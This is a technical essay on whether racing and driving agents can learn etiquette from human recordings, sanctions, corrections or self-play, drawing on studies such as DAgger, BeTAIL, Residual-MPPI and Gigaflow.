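1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the policy play, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Have the expert supply the right action for each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

"A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning" tested DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a kart-racing game, on a track that floats in space. An agent that only imitated the expert's laps did not fall off less often when trained on more of them, because the laps were so similar. DAgger added one lap of corrected data per round, and its policy almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after 15. More data therefore doesn't solve compounding error if it closely resembles the data the agent already has.

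With DAgger, the extra loss grows roughly as uTε, where ε is now the error rate in situations the agent gets into. The factor u is the most that one mistake can add to the loss if the expert takes over straight afterwards. It is small when a good driver could recover within a few steps, and much larger when the agent has already entered a corner so fast that even a champion couldn't avoid a collision and the disruption that follows.

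Applying DAgger to etiquette is also difficult because an expert who labels situations at a desk may be more polite than the same person in a race. Still, a few corrections may help a lot. *Cortex* (2026), which presents a behaviour-cloned agent for the shooter Quake, reports that the Pixels to Play project has more than 8,300 hours of recorded human play and also trains on human corrections, which make up less than 1% of its annotated data.

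### Restraint leaves little to copy

A driver who sees a gap and decides not to lunge for it produces the same recording as one who never saw the gap. This hardly matters in familiar situations, because an agent trained to imitate the recordings doesn't lunge either. In new situations, the agent has to infer which features of the scene made people hold back.

The recording also doesn't show why drivers leave room. Suppose that 90% of drivers leave room in ranked races, where they fear a penalty, and 40% do in casual races. If the two kinds of race look the same to the imitator and supply equal amounts of data, it will leave room 65% of the time in both. Adding a label for the type of race would fix that, but the agent might then race in a private league that has strict human stewards and no automatic penalties. People would leave room there, but the imitator may not, because it may have learned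 to leave room only where penalties are automatic.

An imitator that copies people's behavior without their reasons can also end up better behaved than they are. Drivers who leave room only because they fear the stewards may start barging once the stewards are gone. An imitator trained only on their supervised races will probably keep leaving room, because its behavior doesn't depend on that fear.

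Unlike both, a norm-follower in Bicchieri's sense would leave room as long as it expected others to do the same, and would reconsider if they stopped. To learn this, an imitator would need recordings that include groups in which the norm had collapsed. *UBCL* (2025) reviews earlier attempts to model players by imitation and concludes that they reproduce recorded play faithfully but do poorly on behaviour the recordings don't contain.

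Preparing the data can remove examples of restraint as well. NitroGen's 40,000 hours of footage come from videos that display the player's controller inputs, and Cortex reports that NitroGen's developers filtered them by the density of actions. A filter that favours frequent inputs would tend to drop footage of a Minecraft player standing aside while someone else uses a furnace. It would do less harm in racing, where drivers hold down the throttle even while waiting behind another car.

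So the third premise is reasonable for everyday conduct in familiar situations, but it fails when an agent has to recognise that a familiar rule applies to an unfamiliar case.

### What later training changes

Designers often use imitation as a starting point and then train the agent to win. To stop it from forgetting what it copied, they can penalise it for departing from the original policy. For a single choice, the best policy under such a penalty follows a simple rule:

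new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

Here r is the reward for an action and β is the strength of the penalty for change. Suppose the imitator retaliates 5% of the time. If retaliating earns more reward than driving on, later training raises that rate to 12.5% when the difference is β, 28% when it is twice β, and 51% when it is three times β. If retaliating instead earns three times β less than driving on, because of a collision penalty for example, the rate falls to about 0.3%. Later training can therefore erode or repair copied etiquette, depending on what it rewards.

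BeTAIL offers some evidence that limiting later corrections helps preserve a copied style. Weaver and colleagues trained a network on human laps, froze it, and trained a second network to make small corrections. In their main test, the second network could change the steering by at most 5% of its maximum in either direction. When they removed this limit, the agent lapped faster but its steering oscillated more. With the limit, steering stayed smooth even when the second network was rewarded for progress instead of for resembling humans.

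A car can still cause a collision within the steering limit. The steering command ranges up to 30 degrees, so 5% is 1.5 degrees. By a rough calculation, a car with 2.5 m between its axles that holds an extra 1.5 degrees at 72 km/h moves about 2 m sideways in one second, which is enough to hit a car alongside.

### Human laps on an empty track

BeTAIL uses human racing data, but it was not designed to test whether such data teaches racing etiquette. The recordings come from time trials, in which drivers compete for the fastest lap instead of fighting for position. The main dataset was 49 laps of one track, each by a different expert-level player, about 1.6 hours in total.

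The agent's inputs described its own motion, contact with walls and the shape of the track, but not other cars. Twenty copies drove at once to speed up the experiment, but none had any information about the others.

The second stage of training used adversarial imitation, in which a classifier learns to distinguish the agent's driving from the humans' and the agent earns reward when the classifier labels its driving as human. The classifier received the same inputs as the agent, which included no information about rivals, so it couldn't detect when the agent cut across one.

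| Driver | Average lap time | Average change in steering per step |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 121.5 s | 0.0067 rad |
| BeTAIL | 129.2 s | 0.014 rad |
| Reinforcement learning for progress, same number of steps | 131.2 s | 0.093 rad |

BeTAIL changed its steering about twice as much per step as the humans did, while the agent trained only on reward changed it about 14 times as much. Imitation clearly passed on part of the human driving style. The network trained only on recordings, without BeTAIL's corrections, finished some laps on the track it had seen and none on a new one, which is consistent with its errors compounding.

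Weaver and colleagues scored completed laps, lap times and smoothness, but a driver can steer smoothly and still hit another car. They didn't measure conduct, and these recordings and inputs gave them hardly any to measure. BASALT's judges did answer questions about harm, but its behaviour-cloning agent was too poor at the tasks to reach many situations where causing harm would have helped it.

### An experiment with matched provocations

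A direct test would put four kinds of driver through the same situations:

- human players from the same community as the recordings, but whose own driving nobody used for training
- an imitator trained on a random sample of the recordings
- a filtered imitator trained on an equal amount of driving by people with good ratings
- an agent trained with collision penalties and no recordings, as Sophy was

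In each run, a scripted car brakes for no reason on a straight, leans on the driver in a corner, or taps the driver from behind. It then stays within reach for 30 seconds, so that the driver has a chance to retaliate. Every provocation needs a matching run in which the scripted car drives normally, because contact alone doesn't distinguish revenge from clumsiness. These invented results show why:

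| Driver | Later contacts in 1,000 provoked runs | Contacts in 1,000 normal runs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 70 | 20 | 50 |
| Imitator | 70 | 65 | 5 |

After a provocation, the imitator touches the other car exactly as often as the humans do. But it does so nearly as often when nobody has provoked it, so it has copied very little retaliation and is simply bad at driving near other cars. Stewards who don't know which driver is which should also review the contacts, since a driver shaken by a provocation may hit the other car by accident.

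A thousand provocations per group would be enough to measure a 5% rate to within about 1.4 percentage points and distinguish it from the 1.7% in the earlier filtering example. A hundred would be too few. For the humans, the number of drivers matters as well as the number of runs. If 100 people each face ten provocations and five of them do all the retaliating, the true share of people who retaliate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. People who get hit ten times in an afternoon will also guess what is being tested. Five hundred drivers with two provocations each would be better. Each kind of agent should come from several separate training runs.

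If the imitator retaliates about as often as the humans and the filtered imitator retaliates less, then imitation copies conduct and the ratings reflect how often players retaliate. If both imitators retaliate about as often as the humans, the filter has selected for something else, perhaps speed or luck.

Two changes would test whether the agents had learned anything more general. The researchers could delete every example of one car leaning on another from the recordings before training, and see how the imitators react when a car leans on them. They could also show a message on the screen in half the races saying that penalties are off. If the humans become rougher in those races and the imitators don't, the imitators have copied the humans' restraint but not its dependence on penalties.

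The test should include a chance to be courteous as well as a temptation. The scripted car could brake a little early, so that an ordinary driver sometimes bumps it and gains a place. The researchers could then count how often each driver gives the place back. The agent trained with penalties might well have the fewest collisions of the four and never give back a place, because its reward includes nothing for doing so. If the filtered imitator did give places back, it would have learned some etiquette from the recordings that collision penalties don't cover.

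## Learning etiquette from sanctions, corrections and self-play

A recording of a race shows what the drivers did, but not how people judged it. Penalties, protests and angry messages show those judgements, so an agent might learn etiquette from which actions provoke them. Designers can also correct an agent after training, or have many agents drive together and see what conventions they settle into.

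### Watching who gets punished

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues explain their approach with the example of a car horn. Any nearby driver can honk at a bad manoeuvre. If a public database recorded every honk, and every time a driver could have honked but didn't, a newcomer could learn a city's driving customs from it.

The agents in Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, live in small game worlds and can zap one another at short range. One zap freezes the target for 25 steps. Another one soon afterwards costs the target 10 points and removes it from the game for 25 steps. Every agent sees a record of all the zaps, and of all the moments when an agent had somebody in range and held back, which counts as approval. Each agent then does three things at once:

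1. It trains a classifier on the record to predict, from what an agent saw a moment earlier, whether that agent would zap.
2. It receives a bonus for zapping when its own classifier predicts a zap, and a penalty for zapping when the classifier doesn't. In the main experiments the penalty was twice the bonus.
3. It learns by reinforcement learning to maximise its game score plus these extra rewards.

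Agents in this setup obey norms because other agents zap them if they don't. They get no reward for obeying, so an agent trained this way may behave badly among players who never punish anyone.

In one of the two test games, 16 agents plant and eat berries of three colours. A colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so the group does best by planting a single colour. But planting takes time away from eating, and half the agents get double points for red berries while the other half get double points for green. In the other game, the agents have to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up, and some must clean while others eat.

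Groups with the classifier earned more in both games than groups without it, and in the berry game the leading colour covered more than half the field on average. Agents with the classifier zapped about as often as those without it in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game, so the gain must have come from whom they zapped and when.

Some groups settled on blue berries, even though no agent prefers them to red or green ones. The method amplifies whatever pattern of punishment happens to arise early. An agent that learns from sanctions can learn what a community punishes, but if the community's ethos is vile, the agent will help enforce it.

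Vinitsky and colleagues also tested changes to the design in the cleaning game. Agents that learned only from zaps they had seen themselves did better than agents with no classifier, but worse than agents with the public record. When the classifier kept learning throughout, earnings rose sharply and then fell, so they froze it partway through training in the main version. One possible reason for the fall is that once a norm succeeds and nobody commits an offence, the classifier gets no more examples of it and may stop recognising it as an offence. A racing service that retrained an agent on only the latest season's penalties could have the same problem.

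### Penalties as training data for racing

Stewards' rulings and players' protests are a ready source of sanctions in racing, but the classifier would need changes to use them. Its input is a single frame, which worked because the agents' colours showed what they had recently done. A single frame of two cars on a straight doesn't show whether the car in front has already made the one defensive move it is allowed. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest using short video clips instead.

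Stewards and players also let many offences pass. In training, Vinitsky and colleagues gave the punished cases and the unpunished cases equal total weight, so an accurate classifier flags any situation in which punishment is more common than average, even if it is still rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of close encounters lead to a penalty:

| Situation | Actual chance of a penalty | Classifier's output with equal weights |
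|---|---|---|
| Weaving on a straight | 10% | 0.92 |
| Racing side by side through a corner | 2% | 0.67 |
| Following at a distance | 0.5% | 0.33 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier correctly flags weaving, but it also flags ordinary side-by-side racing. With unweighted data, it would flag neither. Someone who knows racing would have to choose a cut-off that separates weaving from side-by-side racing, so the norm would no longer come from the sanctions alone.

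Punishment can also be selfish. The agents in both games sometimes zap a rival just to get its food, and the classifier can't distinguish this from disapproval. Players who report an opponent hoping to gain a place create the same problem, which is a reason to prefer stewards' rulings to raw reports.

### Practising on pointless rules

A group has to learn to impose sanctions before sanctions can teach anyone a norm. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) studied this with another berry game in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*. Agents can choose from 24 kinds of berry and earn 4 points for each berry they eat. One kind is poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent eats it, every further berry earns that agent only 1 point. By then the agent has probably eaten many other berries, so it can't easily tell which one caused the drop.

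A taboo makes the feedback faster. In two of the three versions of the game, when an agent eats the poisonous berry, the others see that agent change colour. An agent that hits any player with a punishing beam loses 20 points, and the target loses 35. If the colour change has marked the target, the agent using the beam also receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15. In the third version, a "silly rule" makes a harmless berry taboo as well.

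The taboo on poison helped the agents. Adding the pointless taboo helped them further in the middle stages of learning, because they learned to punish and comply faster and more reliably.

Köster and colleagues' explanation is practice. Aiming the beam at a marked player takes the same skill whichever berry the player ate, and two taboos give agents more chances to learn it. A rough calculation shows how much this can matter to a beginner. Hitting somebody at random pays only if the chance that they are marked is more than 20/35, or 57%. If players pick berries at random, a player who has eaten ten since last being punished is marked with probability

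1 − (23/24)¹⁰ = 35% under one taboo

1 − (22/24)¹⁰ = 58% under two

A beginner who fires at random therefore loses points under one taboo and roughly breaks even under two. A later paper, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, also concludes that apparently pointless rules can help agents learn to follow and enforce norms in general.

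However, the game defines what is forbidden, marks the offenders and rewards the agents that punish them, so the agents learn to enforce a rule that somebody else wrote. A single racing agent that joins a league of humans wouldn't gain much from silly rules, because the humans already know how to complain. Silly rules might be more useful for training a whole population of agents from scratch.

### Correcting a finished agent

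Retraining an agent for every new rule takes a lot of computation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *Residual-MPPI* by adjusting the original Gran Turismo Sophy while it was driving, without changing its trained network or knowing its reward function. They wanted to keep Sophy off the grass because driving on it is riskier on a real track than in the game.

The correction works in five steps:

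1. A separate network learns to predict how the car will move, from laps that Sophy drives with some random noise added to its controls.
2. Ten times a second, the planner uses this network to work out where Sophy's own choices would take the car over the next 1.5 seconds.
3. It generates 500 slightly altered versions of that plan.
4. It scores each version on two things, a new rule and how likely Sophy would have been to choose those actions.
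5. It averages the best versions, carries out the first action and starts again.

Leaving out a discount for later steps, the score of a plan is

Σ [new reward + w × log(probability that Sophy would choose the action)]

where w sets how closely the planner keeps to Sophy's habits. The new reward here was a huge penalty for leaving the course. The probability term is essential, because it carries Sophy's skill into the new plan. Without it, the car went off at the first corner. Wang and colleagues point out that a planner concerned only with staying on course could satisfy the rule by standing still, much like the agent that pulled over when Sony AI made its collision penalties too large.

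Sony AI reports that this method needs as few as 100 laps of "corrective data", compared with 80,000 for the baseline, which is called Residual-SAC and trains a new policy to modify Sophy's actions. The paper gives a less dramatic picture:

| Driver | Laps of data for the correction | Average lap time | Steps off course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Sophy | None | 117.8 s | 93.1 |
| Residual-MPPI before fine-tuning | About 2,000 | 123.3 s | 9.0 |
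| Residual-MPPI after fine-tuning | About 2,100 | 122.9 s | 4.4 |
| Residual-SAC | Over 80,000 | 130.0 s | 0.9 |

The 100 laps only fine-tuned a network that had already learned from about 2,000. Counting both, the method used about 38 times less data than the baseline, not 800 times less, and the first 2,000 laps produced most of the improvement. The saving is still impressive, since Residual-SAC couldn't complete a lap after training on 2,000. By the end of training, Residual-SAC left the course less often but was seven seconds slower.

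The network used the laps in the "corrective data" to learn how the car moves, and the correction came from a formula that Wang and colleagues wrote by hand. That name, too, is misleading if it suggests that somebody showed Sophy how to drive better.

The experiment measured lap times and track limits, so it doesn't show that Residual-MPPI can make an agent fairer to its rivals. To do that, the new reward would need a term for conduct such as leaving a car's width in a corner, and the network would have to predict what the other drivers will do. Each plan also covers only 1.5 seconds, less time than a long straight takes, so a rule against a second defensive move would need a record of the first. If those problems could be solved, the method would suit games with many communities, because each league could add its own rule on blocking to the same agent.

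### Order without demonstrations

Self-play produced poor racing manners in Gran Turismo, but it has done much better in simulated road traffic. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driving policy in the Gigaflow simulator without any recordings of human driving. The same network controls up to 150 road users in each simulated world, each with its own destinations to reach. Over a full training run, they drive 1.6 billion km.

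Each agent gets its own random reward weights for things such as collisions, lane-keeping and red lights, and can't see the other agents' weights. Some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against the flow of traffic. An agent that relied on others being considerate would crash often, so this variety serves some of the same purpose as Sony AI's mixed field of opponents did for Sophy.

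The agents learned orderly driving gradually. In one test, a blocked road forced several lanes to merge into one. After about a billion simulated steps, only the cars on the right got through. By five billion, cars were merging but those in the leftmost lane usually failed, and by 100 billion every car got through without incident. The agents also learned to take turns in zipper merges. In a version of the simulator with less noise and every driver set to prioritise safety, they averaged over 3 million km between incidents.

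The agents learned all of this without demonstrations, but Cusumano-Towner and colleagues wrote some of the norms into the reward by penalising collisions, running red lights and driving out of lane. The merging behaviour is better evidence that a norm emerged, because no reward term specified who should go first.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, show what can happen when a rule is missing from the reward. They trained similar agents on a map of Tartu, in Estonia, with no penalty for ignoring stop signs, because they wanted the cars to stop only when they had to give way. They then watched 117 stop-sign violations in a standard test:

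- In 62%, there was no other car that the agent needed to give way to.
- In 24%, the agent gave way but stopped in the wrong place.
- In 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

The agents had mostly learned the part of the rule that prevents crashes, but not the convention that a driver stops even when there is no risk of a crash. Self-play will tend to miss the many conventions of etiquette that are like this.

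An explicit penalty did not guarantee compliance either. Running a red light incurred a penalty, but the simulator represented each light as a line across only the incoming lane. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues examined, the agent drove around the line through the oncoming lane.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

Agents that learn only from each other can also develop shared habits that no human has. If the reward doesn't rule it out, an agent may reach its destination in reverse or on the wrong side of the road, and its copies will have no trouble driving around it. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) summarises Cornelisse and Vinitsky's remedy as keeping self-play close to a reference policy based on human driving. They trained their first version, from 2024, on only 200 traffic scenarios because the simulator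 was slow.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, repeated the idea with over 100 times as much simulated experience. They first trained a policy by behaviour cloning on a small sample of human driving and froze it as an "anchor". A new policy then learned by self-play, with +1 for reaching its destination, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and a penalty for differing from the anchor:

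loss = self-play loss + λ × KL(anchor ‖ policy)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the anchor gives way at a junction 90% of the time, the divergence is 0 for a policy that does the same, 0.37 for one that gives way half the time, and 3.8 for one that gives way 1% of the time. The penalty discourages departures from the anchor's bad habits as well as its good ones.

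Cornelisse and colleagues tested the policies among replays of real human trajectories. At-fault collisions are those that the tested car caused:

| Training method | Human driving used | Drives with an at-fault collision |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% |
| Self-play with an anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% |
| Self-play with an anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% |
| Self-play with an anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% |
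| Imitation | 30 minutes | 12.5% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% |

Adding half an hour of human driving data to self-play cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and more data hardly helped. Cornelisse and colleagues also describe the agents anchored to human data as more considerate. These agents kept longer gaps, avoided cutting in and gave way at junctions. They took 64 steps on average to finish a drive, compared with 38 for agents trained by self-play alone.

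But the anchored agent left the road in 1.4% of drives, up from 0.6%, so the share of drives completed without a collision or leaving the road was almost the same, at 96.8% compared with 96.7%. The anchor made the agent easier to share a road with, but not more successful overall. In the 200 hardest scenarios, its at-fault collision rate was still between 2.1% and 2.8%.

This test can show only a limited amount about manners because the replayed drivers can't react by thanking someone for giving way or braking to avoid a pushy driver. *SPACeR* and *TerraZero* differ on how strong the human influence should be. *SPACeR* (2025) replaces the small anchor with a large model of human driving, while *TerraZero* (2026) objects that such training ties an agent to what the recorded drivers did. For a racing agent, a designer could apply the penalty only when another car is close, so that the agent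 can find its own lines on an empty track. The human recordings would then have to show drivers racing each other, unlike the solo laps used for BeTAIL.

### Why traffic says little about racing

*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) notes that most successes of self-play come from variants of zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and that driving is probably not one of them. On a public road, letting someone merge delays a driver by a second or two. Blocking the merge gains the driver almost nothing, and if everybody does it, the junction jams, so the agents have a selfish reason to be orderly.

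Racing weakens the incentive to behave well, because a driver can gain by holding a rival back. If a driver gives up 1 m of progress to hold a rival back by 5 m, the reward weights published for the camera-driven Gran Turismo agent deduct 1 point for the lost progress and add 12 points for the 4 m gained on the rival, a net gain of 11. In Gigaflow, the same manoeuvre would only delay the driver. Its agents never had an incentive to block, so their good behaviour doesn't show that they would avoid blocking if they had one.

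The results may carry over better to situations where racing drivers share a goal, such as getting through the first corner without a pile-up. Even in traffic, though, where they gained nothing by beating anyone, the agents that Cornelisse and colleagues trained by self-play alone drove aggressively through narrow gaps. A direct test would start with the traffic reward, gradually increase a bonus for passing, and record when the agents begin to block or force each other off the road.

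Each source of norms has its own way of failing:

| Source of the norm | Data needed | Typical failure | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written penalties | Stewards' advice and many test races | Loopholes or timidity | The agent rams without penalty, or hangs back |
| Rewards written by a language model | A stated goal, a judge and human feedback | The judge prefers a rude winner | Stewards reject the top-ranked agent |
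| Imitation | Recordings of players competing with each other | Copied bad habits, and mistakes in rare situations | The agent retaliates, or hits cars that nobody in the recordings would have hit |
| Public sanctions | A record of punishments and of chances to punish that nobody took | Confusing what is punished with what is wrong | The agent avoids or punishes fair moves |
| Corrections to a finished agent | The trained policy, a model of the car and a written rule | Conduct outside the rule doesn't improve | The agent stays on the track but still squeezes rivals |
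| Self-play alone | A simulator and a reward | Habits that don't suit people | Clean races against copies, collisions with humans |
| Self-play with a human anchor | A simulator and about 30 minutes of human driving | Too little guidance in difficult encounters | Good averages, but more collisions in the hardest cases |
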